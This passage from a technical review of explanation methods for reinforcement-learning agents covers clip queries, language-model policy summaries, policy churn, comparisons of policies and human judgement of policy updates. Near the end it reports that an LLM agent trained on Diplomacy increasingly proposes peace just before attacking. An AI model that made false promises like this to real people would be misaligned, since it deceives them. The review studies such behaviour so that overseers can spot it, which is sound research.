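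Queries can also give a false impression of how often the agent succeeds. One participant set an end lane to find out whether the car could reach it, and the experimenter had to explain that the system shows only clips in which it does. Suppose the car gets stuck in lane 1 on 200 occasions and reaches lane 4 after 60 of them. A query with both conditions returns only clips from those 60, so the user never sees the other 140. An empty result can mean either that the agent never does what the user asked for or that the right circumstances never came up in the recordings.

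The biggest limitation is that users have to suspect a behaviour before they can ask about it. In the debugging study, the researchers told participants what was wrong with the car and showed it to them. Nobody would think to ask a music recommender about *The Final Countdown* without having noticed it first. Amitai and colleagues imagine users starting with HIGHLIGHTS and moving on to queries once something looks odd. This would suit a car that tries to crash, but for a low-stakes habit, users would probably do better starting with random clips.

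Language models could remove the need for menus. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the user types a question, and five cooperating language-model agents pick a suitable explanation method and run it. The reply may cover the most influential variables, the expected outcomes or what would have happened otherwise. Kim and colleagues report high accuracy in matching questions to methods, but a well-chosen method can still give a wrong or unhelpful answer. Amitai and colleagues considered using a language model to write ASQ-IT's queries, but worried that removing the menus' limits on what users ask would reduce performance.

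### Putting episodes into words

A written summary can reveal a pattern that no one has asked about. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write such summaries from recordings. *From Actions to Words*, the 2026 conference version, adds a harder environment and a larger evaluation.

A language model can't read a grid of numbers well, so a program first writes a caption for every step. For an agent that has to find a key and unlock a door, the program might write that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left, and that it turns left. The program stores each caption with the reward and the episode number. The prompt then contains fifty captioned episodes, a description of the task and instructions for the output. One instruction in the first version was to "Generate a summary that captures the essence of the agent's policy."

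In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, an episode can be too long for the model to read at once. The system then splits the captions into parts, has the model summarize each part, and has it summarize the summaries. This saves space but makes it hard to recover how often anything happened. If four partial summaries all contain "occasionally", the model can't work out a rate from them in the last step.

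The model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so the system generates several summaries and keeps one. A second model converts each summary into a vector that represents its meaning. The system averages the vectors, ranks the summaries by their distance from the average, and picks the one in the middle of the ranking. In the first version, this was the fifth closest of ten. Admoni and colleagues found that summaries near the average tended to be general, while those further away had more specific details. The procedure therefore balances generality against detail, but it does not check accuracy. If most of the summaries contain the same mistake, the chosen one probably will too.

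The resulting claims describe recurring behaviour. The agent that unlocks doors "consistently turns towards the nearest key or door", and the survival agent regularly makes basic tools but struggles with advanced achievements. *From Actions to Words* supports such claims with performance figures, which for the door agent are a success rate of 93% and an average episode of about 20 steps. But an agent could succeed that often without favouring the nearest object. A better test would count the recorded steps at which a key was in view and calculate how often the agent turned towards the nearest one.

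### Experts as a check

As an independent check, graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries under the same guidelines. The researchers split the summaries into individual claims and compared them, counting a full match as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and no match as 0. Recall is the share of an expert's claims that the model's summary covered. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the experts supported, including claims they accepted when asked but hadn't written themselves. If a summary contains ten claims, and the experts accept eight, partly accept one and reject one, its precision is 8.5/10 = 0.85.

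Across eight agents, recall averaged 0.840 and precision averaged 0.839. In the paper's results, four of the agents scored below 0.8 on at least one of these measures, although the paper describes both as consistently above 0.8. The lowest recall was 0.687, for the door agent, and the lowest precision was 0.769, for an agent that dodges moving obstacles.

Precision only roughly measures how many claims the model invented. An expert who has seen two minutes of video may reject a true claim about something that happened off screen, or accept a false one because it sounds right. All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which describes something like a mental act that no recording of moves could show.

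The summary of an agent that chose its actions at random in Crafter correctly described the agent as ineffective, but also listed "Predictable Behavior" and blamed the agent for not learning from past failures. The agent's actions were unpredictable, though its poor results may be predictable, and it had no strategy to adapt. This summary still had the highest precision of all eight, 0.929. Agreement with experts is evidence that a summary matches what people would conclude from the video, which is weaker than evidence that it would help anyone predict the agent.

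### Preferred, but no more accurate

Of the 200 people recruited for the user study, 192 remained after exclusions. Participants watched a two-minute video of an agent in the door task, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS summary of that agent on eight qualities, such as how satisfying the explanation was. They rated the written summary higher on all eight. When asked directly which they preferred, 75.5% chose the written summary.

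In the second task, each participant was given only one kind of summary and matched it to one of three short videos. They did this for three agents: one that headed efficiently for the key and door, one that saw only a small area around itself, and one that moved at random. Both groups did better than chance (one in three). *From Actions to Words* describes the text as equal or better for identification, but none of the differences was significant. For the agent with limited sight, people given the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

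So participants strongly preferred text, but it did not clearly improve their understanding. One participant had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." The participant mistook a guess for an explanation, because the language model was given only captions of what the agent did and had no access to the network that chose the turns.

### When a language model expects the wrong behaviour

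Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested for false statements more directly in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. (The lead author is not the Zhang of *CausalXRL*.) Their method explains single decisions. They train a decision tree to imitate the policy, then follow the tree's yes-or-no questions for the current state. A language model writes the explanation from the resulting list of conditions.

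The main test environment was a simulated disaster site with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Zhang and colleagues programmed the agents' strategies by hand, so they knew the right answers. In one strategy the agents helped victims as soon as they found them, in another they explored every room first, and in a third they followed a fixed route and ignored everyone. For comparison, the language model sometimes received a sample of the agent's states and actions instead of the tree's conditions, or no information about its behaviour at all. An expert then checked by hand whether each explanation identified the strategy:

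| Strategy | Conditions from the tree | Sample of states and actions | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue at once | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

The first two rows cover only moments when rescuing and exploring would lead to the same action, and each figure is based on 20 explanations. Without the tree, explanations from the language model, GPT-4, were based on the assumption that agents at a disaster site would rescue people. Adding a sample of the agents' actual behaviour almost never changed this.

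This matters for written summaries of unwanted behaviour, which is by definition not what a reader of the task description would expect. SySLLM also gives a language model recorded states and actions, but it supplies whole episodes, which might make unexpected patterns easier to spot. Apart from the random ones, the agents in its evaluation mostly did what their tasks required, so a model that simply described sensible play would have got many of its claims right. Both papers used models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, and newer ones may rely more on the recordings.

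Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, or statements with no basis in fact. Explanations based on the tree contained far fewer. Explanations based on a sample of behaviour sometimes contained more than those based on no information, apparently because the language model wrote more cautiously in that case. The number of hallucinations was unrelated to how well the language model predicted the agent's next action from its own explanation. For the agents on a fixed route, it predicted 65% of actions correctly from the sample but never identified the reason for them.

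In a study with 29 participants, people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and then predicted again. They predicted better with explanations based on the tree than with no explanation, explanations based on a sample, or the tree's conditions in a plain template. The odds ratios range from 4.0 to 18.1, but the main text and the appendix give them for different comparisons. Participants predicted about as well with the tree-based explanations as with those written by a human expert, but preferred the expert's.

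Participants had no clear preference between explanations based on the tree and those based on a sample, even though the tree-based ones led to better predictions. In interviews, some admitted that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much, because it could have been true of another agent.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark anything false or illogical. The odds of marking an explanation were 1.62 times as high when it contained a false statement, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10. The study is too small to show whether people miss every mistake or are good at spotting them, so the evidence is too weak to establish the paper's conclusion that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. It still gives no reason to rely on readers to catch them.

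### Words and clips together

A written summary can be false, whereas a clip shows only what happened, though it can mislead viewers about what is typical. But a summary can give a condition and a frequency that would take hours of video to convey, for example "the car moved left in 560 of the 800 cases when it was stuck behind another vehicle, and in most of the rest the left lane was full".

The published SySLLM summaries rarely give frequencies as numbers. They use words such as "frequently", "consistently" and "occasionally", which could mean 2% to one reader and 20% to another. If asked for numbers, the language model might get them wrong, because it would have to count events across thousands of captions. An ordinary program can count the events, and the model can then write the sentence.

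Users need a suspicion to test before they can write a query, and they could also get one from a written summary. To check the claim that an agent turns towards the nearest key, for example, a user could have a system like ASQ-IT search for the moments when a key was in view and the agent turned away. The user would then see the exceptions and how many there were. *From Actions to Words* lists questions in plain language as future work, though mainly as a way to get further explanations rather than to check the summary. Such checks will matter more when language models summarize training runs that are too long for any expert to review.

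A written summary is limited by its captions, just as a query is limited by its predicates. If the captions leave out the car's speed, the summary can't reveal that the car speeds up behind motorcycles.

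## Comparing policies and explaining an update

A policy update replaces a policy with a changed version after further training or feedback. Any description of the old policy, in clips or in words, is then out of date. An update may stop a car from tailgating but also make it brake needlessly near motorcycles. Someone who has to approve the new version could watch a summary of each policy, but if the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell whether the car's driving has changed or only the traffic around it.

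Researchers have paid far less attention to comparing policies than to explaining one at a time. Saulières lists only two works under policy comparison.

### How much a policy has changed

The simplest comparison is a number. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measure the change between policies π and π′ in a state s as

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σ_a |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

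W is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. Suppose the old policy gives 0.7 to moving left, 0.2 to slowing down and 0.1 to keeping its speed, and the new one gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Then 0.3 has moved from moving left to slowing down, so W is 0.3. A value of 0 means nothing has changed in that state, and 1 means the policies have no action in common. Schaul and colleagues then average W over many states, usually those the agent met in training.

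The average change in a policy can be tiny even when its effect is disastrous. For example, two driving policies might be compared over 100 equally weighted states, two of which have a stopped truck ahead. In those two states, the old policy always brakes and the new one always accelerates, while the policies are identical in the other 98. The average change is (2 × 1 + 98 × 0) / 100 = 0.02, yet those two states could account for every crash under the new policy. Shifting 0.02 of the probability between actions in all 100 states would give the same average, but the car might drive almost exactly as before. If the car switched from overtaking on the left to overtaking on the right in 40 states, the average would be 0.4, possibly with no effect on safety.

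Weighting states by how often they occur doesn't solve this, since stopped trucks are rare and would count for even less. If the states come from recordings of the old policy, the average also leaves out situations that only the new policy reaches.

The measure is more informative when the states all belong to one behaviour. No action's probability can change by more than W in a given state. So if W averages 0.02 over the observations in which the car is close behind another, the tailgating measure from earlier can't have changed by more than 0.02. An average of 0.02 over all states doesn't guarantee this.

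### Change without a purpose

Successive policies differ far more than practitioners expected. Schaul and colleagues studied two agents that learn Q-values for Atari games and take the action with the highest Q-value. A single update of the network changed that action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000. If every update changed the action in 10% of states, ten million updates would change it a million times in the average state. The first and last policies can differ in at most 100% of states, so adding up the changes from each update greatly overstates the net change.

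Schaul and colleagues call this rapid change policy churn, because much of it seems unnecessary. In Pong, an agent that arguably already played optimally still changed its action in about 5% of states per update. Very different policies can perform equally well if, for instance, going up and then left leads to the same place as going left and then up. The researchers think churn most likely comes from noisy updates combined with a deep network in which training on one state can affect all the others. Churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of training data, but fell sharply when they restricted learning to a linear function.

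In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) also found churn in PPO and two other popular algorithms. PPO discourages large changes in the policy, but only for states in the current training batch, so the policy can change too much elsewhere. Tang and Berseth added a penalty for changing the network's output on a second batch of states. The penalty raised the average return from 3,014 to 4,917 with a simulated four-legged robot and a network four times the usual width, so some churn is probably harmful.

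Churn makes it harder to explain an update, because a comparison of the old and new policies will show many differences unrelated to the update's purpose. If 12% of a car's actions change after users give feedback, a developer should first check how many change after the same amount of training without the feedback.

### Following both policies from the same moment

Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, from *I Don't Think So*, finds moments at which two agents would act differently and shows what each does next. One agent leads and the program consults the other:

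1. The program runs the leader and, in each state, checks which action the other agent would take.
2. If the actions differ, it saves the state and lets the other agent continue from there for a few steps (five in the game Frogger and ten on the highway).
3. It restores the saved state and continues with the leader until the next disagreement.
4. After ten episodes, it pairs each of the other agent's paths with the leader's path from the same state, and ranks the pairs by importance.
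5. It keeps the five most important pairs, but skips those that overlap too much with a pair already chosen or in which the two paths quickly rejoin.

The program then repeats this with the roles reversed, because the leading policy determines which situations come up. The run led by the new policy is essential for explaining an update, since the new policy may enter situations that the old one avoided.

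The importance of a disagreement is the difference in value between the last states of the two paths:

importance = |V(last state of leader) − V(last state of other agent)|

V is the sum of both agents' valuations of a state, after the program rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one path ends in a state that the agents value at 0.8 and 0.7, and the other in a state they value at 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so the importance is 1. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up ahead of the slow vehicle, the totals might be 1.5 and 1.4. The importance is then only 0.1, even if each agent considered the other's first move a serious mistake, so the measure sensibly filters out harmless differences between the policies.

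But the ranking still depends on the agents' own estimates, as it does in HIGHLIGHTS, so a danger that neither agent has learned to recognize may rank low. This is a particular risk with updates because the new policy usually starts as a copy of the old one and may inherit its mistaken estimates. The algorithm also considers only each agent's preferred action. If an update lowers the probability of braking from 0.51 to 0.49, the two versions may count as disagreeing, but if it raises the probability from 0.51 to 0.99, they do not.

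### Choosing between agents with DISAGREEMENTS

Amitai and Amir tested the algorithm against HIGHLIGHTS, which selects each agent's clips separately. In the first study, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent that was worse at seeing approaching cars averaged 55,000, and one with half as much training averaged 50,000. One group watched HIGHLIGHTS videos of each agent, and the other watched videos that showed two agents together, splitting up each time they disagreed.

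People who saw the disagreements were significantly better at identifying the stronger agent in all three pairs, most clearly in the two that included the expert (p < 0.001). HIGHLIGHTS had misled people about the expert, apparently because one of its five clips showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs, which several viewers took for indecision. The evidence is less convincing for the two weaker agents (p = 0.018), and it isn't certain which of them is better, since their scores are averages of only ten games.

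The second study used three highway agents. One prioritised speed and a clear lane ahead, one kept its distance from all nearby vehicles, and one prioritised speed and the rightmost lane. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary and said which agent showed a given trait more strongly. For one pair of agents, they gave significantly more correct answers with the disagreement summaries (p = 0.014). But Amitai and Amir attribute most of this to chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show the distance-keeping car only in the rightmost lane. On a question about the other pair, people did somewhat worse with the disagreement summaries, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In the five disagreement clips for that pair, the car that prioritised a clear lane happened to have no traffic in front of it, so it drove fast and seemed not to keep its distance.

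Neither study found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction. The studies also don't show how much of the benefit comes from ranking the disagreements. People may find it easier to compare two agents that start from the same moment, in which case a random moment would work just as well.

### Different skills or different priorities

Two policies may disagree because one is worse at the task or because they have different priorities. Someone approving an update needs to know which, since a slower car might have become more cautious or merely less competent. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, collect disagreements in much the same way as Amitai and Amir, then keep only those that seem to come from priorities. A disagreement has to meet three conditions:

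- Both policies are sure of their action. The program turns each policy's Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and takes the largest share. The average of the two largest shares must be above 0.8.
- Both policies value the starting state about equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, their valuations must differ by less than 0.1.
- After ten steps, each policy is about as satisfied with its own outcome as the other is with its own, again to within 0.1.

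If one policy ends up much less satisfied than the other, the program attributes the disagreement to a lack of skill.

They tested the filter on a car that has to merge into the right lane, where another vehicle drives at a constant speed. Merging behind the other vehicle is safer, while merging in front is faster. A cautious policy received no reward for progress along the road. Gajcin and colleagues compared it with policies that received increasing rewards for progress. They also compared each of these with a second policy trained on the same reward, and with one that had only a tenth of the training. The table gives the number of disagreements that passed the filter, out of all those found in 1,000 episodes:

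| Weight on progress | Compared with the cautious policy | Compared with a policy trained on the same reward | Compared with a poorly trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The filter worked well here. With a weight of 1, the car still merged behind the other vehicle, as the cautious car did, and no disagreements passed the filter. With higher weights, it merged in front, and some disagreements passed. A filter is needed because two policies with the same reward and the same amount of training disagreed about two or three times per episode, roughly as often as policies with opposite strategies.

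The test for being sure has a flaw, though, because softmax depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the best of five actions has a Q-value of 900 and the other four have 897. The largest softmax share is e³ / (e³ + 4) = 0.83, which passes the threshold of 0.8. If the designer divides every reward by 100, the agent's best actions stay the same, but the gap shrinks to 0.03 and the largest share falls to about 0.20, which fails. The threshold may therefore need to change for each task, and Gajcin and colleagues list the choice of thresholds as a limitation.

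The program produces an explanation by comparing the states that the two policies reach after ten steps and reporting each feature whose average differs significantly. In the published example, the cautious policy "prefers states with x smaller, y smaller, h smaller, v smaller, u larger". Here y is the position along the road and v is the speed, so the cautious car ends up further back and moving more slowly. A driver would understand "it merges behind the other car" much better. There was no user study. With hundreds of disagreements, a significance test can also pick up differences too small to matter, so the explanation ought to include their size.

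### Describing only the differences

A developer could also describe an update as "the same as before, except that it now slows down when a truck is ahead". This should be shorter than a full account of the new policy, but the reader has to know the old one. The maze experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, in which people used a decision tree to predict an agent's moves, shows that this can be a drawback.

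The complete trees gave every action, while the contrastive ones sometimes referred to a rule that participants had memorized: go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if blocked. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten. Each participant used both kinds of tree in all four combinations of size.

People answered significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when only the contrastive tree was large. They also found the complete tree easier whenever it was small. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the rule in mind took extra effort. Forgetting the rule doesn't explain the results, since 98% of participants applied it correctly when tested halfway through.

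A large complete tree paired with a small contrastive one is the combination most like a small update to a complicated policy. In this case, people took about the same time with either tree. They were right 92% of the time with the contrastive tree and 84% with the complete one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). A complete tree for a real driving policy could have hundreds of endings, and Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive trees to do better as complete ones grow. On the other hand, people in the study had memorized the rule for the maze, and few people could memorize a driving policy.

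Participants had to predict the agent's action. A contrastive tree marks the differences directly, so it would probably do much better if participants had to identify those differences instead. Someone who only has to approve or reject an update might not need to predict every action.

### Judging an update after giving feedback

People may find it especially hard to judge an update they helped to bring about. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each move. Participants learned these values and played three practice games themselves.

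In each of five rounds, they watched the agent play on one board and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The program then chose a new policy to propose from a set of six, each trained in advance with different priorities. It considered only those close to the current policy and picked the one that agreed with the most corrections so far. The proposed policy could therefore match the corrections closely and still do worse on other boards.

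Of 308 people recruited, 280 remained after exclusions. They belonged to four groups, which differed in what they saw after each update:

| Group | People | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board where they had given feedback |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on one of 18 test boards, chosen at random |
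| Greatest difference | 73 | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most |

The three groups that saw the policies side by side chose whether to adopt the new one, after a reminder that updates can make an agent worse. The control group got the new policy automatically. Solomon and colleagues graded each choice by which policy scored higher on the feedback board, and separately by which scored higher on average over the 18 test boards.

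People who saw the board of greatest difference made the most correct choices, judged by the 18-board average. They did better than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and both other groups (p < 0.0001). In the control group, the new policy was better on average in 65% of comparisons, so a person who accepted every update would have been right that often.

Seeing the board of greatest difference helped mainly when an update had made the agent worse on average. In those cases, 72.7% of choices were correct, compared with 42.0% when people saw the board they had given feedback on (p = 0.0002). When an update had improved the agent, the two groups differed little on this measure.

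For the feedback board alone, the same-board group did best. It beat the greatest-difference group (p = 0.04) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001), but its lead over the control group was not significant (p = 0.088). The new policy was better on the feedback board in 74% of the control group's comparisons, which made automatic acceptance hard to beat. When updates had improved the agent, the same-board group made the right choice for the feedback board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the greatest-difference group.

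### Reading the 42%

Solomon and colleagues interpret the low figure as a tendency to assume that feedback helps. That may be part of the explanation, but the same-board group also saw misleading evidence. An update chosen to fit corrections on one board is likely to do well on that board. If it did, participants who accepted it judged correctly what they saw and were wrong only about the other 17 or 18 boards. To separate the two explanations, we would need results for updates that did worse both on the feedback board and on average.

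The percentages and the test statistic are consistent with 56 correct choices out of 77 and 29 out of 69, and the second result is not clearly worse than tossing a coin. The test seems to treat every choice as a separate observation, although one person could make up to five, so the p-values are probably too small. The 31-point gap would likely remain significant in an analysis that accounted for this, but the comparisons with p-values near 0.05 might not.

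The results from the random-board group help answer the question that the DISAGREEMENTS studies left open. People in this group also saw both policies side by side from the same start, but they did much worse than the greatest-difference group, so the choice of situation matters as well as the format.

### Trust and satisfaction

After the fifth round, participants decided whether they or the agent would play a game for a bonus. People in the greatest-difference group chose the agent most often, though only the comparison with the random-board group was significant (p = 0.02). Their final agents averaged 9.77 points on the test boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. The greatest-difference group was the only one in which people who chose the agent had better agents than people who didn't (p = 0.006).

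Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging 4.98 on a seven-point scale for the same board, 4.90 for the greatest difference and 4.61 for a random board. The same-board group gave the highest ratings when asked whether the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. Those ratings were reasonable for the board they had seen, but a designer who relied on them might choose the display with which participants let through more than half of the harmful updates.

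In a seminar talk also called *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon reported a second experiment, this one using the arcade game FruitBot. The board of greatest difference again helped people recognize harmful updates. In both environments, the board of greatest difference and the same board each led to better final agents than a random board or no demonstration.

The grid study used simple agents and switched between six finished policies instead of training one. In real training, a new policy might also differ from the old one in many places unrelated to the feedback. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was artificial and that the participants were not experts.

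### When the greatest difference misleads

The program has to score both policies with the true reward to find the board where they differ most. A designer who has the true reward and 18 test boards could calculate the two averages and reject any update that lowers the score. People are asked to judge updates mostly because nobody has managed to write down exactly what they want. The study shows that a well-chosen board helps people, but leaves open how to choose one in practice.

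Each substitute has a weakness. A program could score the boards with a reward learned from the user's feedback, but if it inferred the wrong reward, it will also score the boards wrongly. It could use the agents' Q-values, as DISAGREEMENTS does, but errors in the Q-values would then affect the scores. It could also pick the board on which the most actions changed. This method needs no reward, but the changes may mostly reflect churn.

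Even with the true reward, the largest difference can point the wrong way. Suppose a new policy gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the remaining one. The average change is

(17 × 1 − 10) / 18 = 7/18 ≈ 0.39

so the new policy is better on average. But the program shows the board with the loss of 10, and the viewer sees only a policy that has become much worse. A random board would show a gain 17 times out of 18. With the signs reversed, the viewer would see one spectacular gain and accept a policy that is worse by 0.39 on average. Some of the wrong choices in the greatest-difference group may have come from cases like this.

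Whether rejecting the first policy would be a mistake depends on what the 10 lost points represent. If they stand for a collision, many people would refuse the update despite the better average, just as they would refuse the car that changed in only two states out of 100. They would want to know both the average change and the loss. A display could show the board with the largest gain next to the one with the largest loss, with a caption such as "better on 17 boards, worse on 1, average change +0.39". Solomon and colleagues instead propose showing the feedback board with the board of greatest difference. This would show whether the agent had followed the corrections, but not how typical the second board was.

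### What changed and why it changed

Most of these methods show what changed without identifying the cause. Policy change measures the size of the change, DISAGREEMENTS and side-by-side boards show where the policies differ and what results, and a contrastive tree lists the conditions under which they differ. For example, a pair of clips can show that a car brakes for motorcycles after an update, but not whether the cause was a new penalty, a few unlucky records or churn.

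Gajcin and colleagues go a little further by separating priorities from skill, although they infer the priorities from where each policy ends up. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir) combines contrastive clips with reward decomposition, which breaks Q-values into parts for each kind of reward. Applied to an update, this could show that the estimated reward for changing lanes fell from 6 points under the old policy to 2 under the new one, which would explain why the new car stays where it is. Finding out why the estimate fell requires information about the training.

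In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, the immediate reason for each update is known exactly. If a user has made nine corrections, and one candidate policy agrees with seven of them and another with five, the program picks the first. Listing those seven corrections would explain why the program chose that policy, but not why the policy walks into lava on another board. That behaviour depends on the rewards used to train the policy beforehand.

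Scores that trace a behaviour to training records are one attempt to explain what caused an update made by training, but they have the weaknesses described earlier. COUNTERPOL finds a nearby policy with a different return, so it describes a possible change instead of explaining one that happened. Tang and Berseth show why training in one state can change the action in another. To a first approximation, the change is the correction made in the training state multiplied by the inner product of the network's gradients for the two states. If the gradients for a truck ahead and a motorcycle ahead point in similar directions, training the car to brake for trucks will also make it brake for motorcycles. A developer could calculate this for a suspicious change, but the approximation covers only one small step, and errors can build up over many.

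Repeating the update would provide stronger evidence. A developer could train from the old policy several times with different random batches, including the new feedback in only half of the runs. If the car brakes for motorcycles in nearly all the runs with the feedback and hardly any of the runs without it, the feedback is the likely cause. If it does so in a few runs of each kind, churn is the more likely cause. This test is practical for a small driving agent, but much less so for a large language model.

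## Behaviour changes in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that negotiate, write software and solve mathematical problems. The state of such an agent is all the text it has received and written. It acts by writing more text, which may include commands that another program carries out, known as tool calls. Most of the methods described so far don't transfer easily to these agents. A program can compare the Q-values of the highway car's five actions, or add up how much probability moves between them after an update, but no program can do this for every message a language model might send.

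Many of these agents don't have Q-values anyway. One common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the agent several times from the same starting point and compares the returns:

advantage of an episode = its return − the average return of its group

Under GRPO, if a game returns 5 and its group averages 3, everything the agent wrote in that game gets an advantage of 2, including a message that lost it an ally. GRPO never estimates the value of a single action, so HIGHLIGHTS would have no action values to base its ranking on.

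Episodes can also run to tens of thousands of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. If each token were a step, a 40-step clip would hold only about 30 words. A behaviour measure could still work, since a program can calculate how likely the model is to give a certain reply in a fixed set of conversations. But someone has to know in advance which reply to look for, so analysts search the transcripts for patterns that become more or less common during training.

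### Two training runs in Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory, negotiate by message and may break their promises. The agent was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model that anyone can download. It gained 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it captured and lost 1 for each it gave up. It also gained 0.2 points for each centre above its starting number and 0.02 for each message sent while armies were moving, and lost 0.1 for a malformed tool call.

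The agent improved in only one of two training runs. Each run had 25 steps of 128 games, for a total of 6,400 games across both runs. At about 50,000 tokens per game, that is about 320 million tokens. Most of the analysis uses 900 games from the successful run.

### Features as labels for text

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as many features, few of them active at once. From the activity x at one token, it calculates

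z = ReLU(Wx + b)

where z has many more entries than x, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second layer reconstructs x from z. Training penalizes both errors in the reconstruction and the total activation, so most features are zero at any given token. Many of the remaining features correspond to something a person can name, such as royal titles.

Yan and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder with about 262,000 features. It belongs to a different model, Google's Gemma 3, which read the transcripts of Qwen's games. The features therefore label the text and reveal nothing directly about Qwen's internal activity. The procedure has six steps:

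1. The program cuts each game into overlapping stretches of 1,024 tokens and records up to 100 of the most active features at each token.
2. It keeps only the text that the agent wrote, and drops the instructions, game updates and replies from tools.
3. It turns each feature's activations in a game into one number. Suppose the feature for royal titles has activations of 2, 5 and 1 and is otherwise zero. The number can be 1 (the feature appeared), 5 (the maximum), 8 (the sum) or the mean.
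4. It calculates how strongly this number correlates with the training step.
5. A language model describes the features with the strongest correlations and rates from 1 to 5 how interesting each one is.
6. The program drops features rated below 3, and a language model groups the rest by meaning.

The grouping matters because single features are often trivial. Readers can infer little about strategy from a feature for words such as "our" and "your", but together with features for "coordinate" and "I propose" it suggests alliance building. Another group combines four features related to Napoleon, empire and royal titles. The features for empire and royal titles rose sharply at step 13, about halfway through the run. A plot of returns would not have shown this change in the agent's language.

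A correlation with the training step shows that a pattern became more common, but not that the reward caused it. About 60% of features correlated positively with the step. This could be because the agent wrote more, since the sum of a feature's activations tends to grow with the length of the text. One successful run is also too few to tell whether imperial language helps the agent win games or arose by chance.

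### Summaries of summaries

Yan and colleagues also had language models summarize the games, much as SySLLM summarizes shorter episodes. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed each game to about 10,000 tokens. It then combined the 36 summaries from each training step, which covered about 1.8 million tokens of play, into a single summary of about 10,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 read the resulting summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour had changed.

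These hypotheses mostly concern long stretches of play. In one, the agent increasingly proposes peace just before it attacks. In others, it grows more hostile to Germany and struggles less with the tool for submitting orders. The features describe more local habits, such as issuing ultimatums, switching to foreign languages and interrupting a line of thought to correct it.

### Hypotheses that experts liked

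Three developers who had built and debugged the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing the source of each. They judged whether each hypothesis was helpful, meaning they would want to explore it further, and whether they could clearly apply it to new examples.

In a separate test, three language models acted as judges. They read two 250-token passages, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and guessed which came later, both with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

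| Source of the hypotheses | Helpful, according to experts | Clear, according to experts | Passed with model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The experts' favourites did worst with the judges, partly because a 250-token passage is only a few paragraphs long. It can contain an ultimatum, but it can hardly show the agent promising peace and then attacking.

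For at least some of the summary hypotheses, the judges also probably saw far fewer pairs of passages than the 50 the paper reports. Three of these hypotheses gained between 20 and 27 percentage points with p-values of 0.65 to 0.75, but with 50 pairs, a gain of 20 points could not produce a p-value much above 0.2. Some of the difference between 21% and 90% may therefore come from sample size.

The program's choice of passages creates another problem, because it took one passage from text that showed the behaviour and the other at random. Suppose the hypothesis is that talk of Napoleon increases, and the program picks a late passage full of it. A judge who knows the hypothesis will correctly choose that passage, even if the agent mentioned Napoleon just as often early on. Passing the test therefore shows that a description fits its examples, but is weak evidence of a trend. When Yan and colleagues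 drew both passages at random, the average gain was still 8.3 points for summaries and fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 for features. They don't give a separate figure for grouped features, which had the most impressive results.

### Thirty-two human readers

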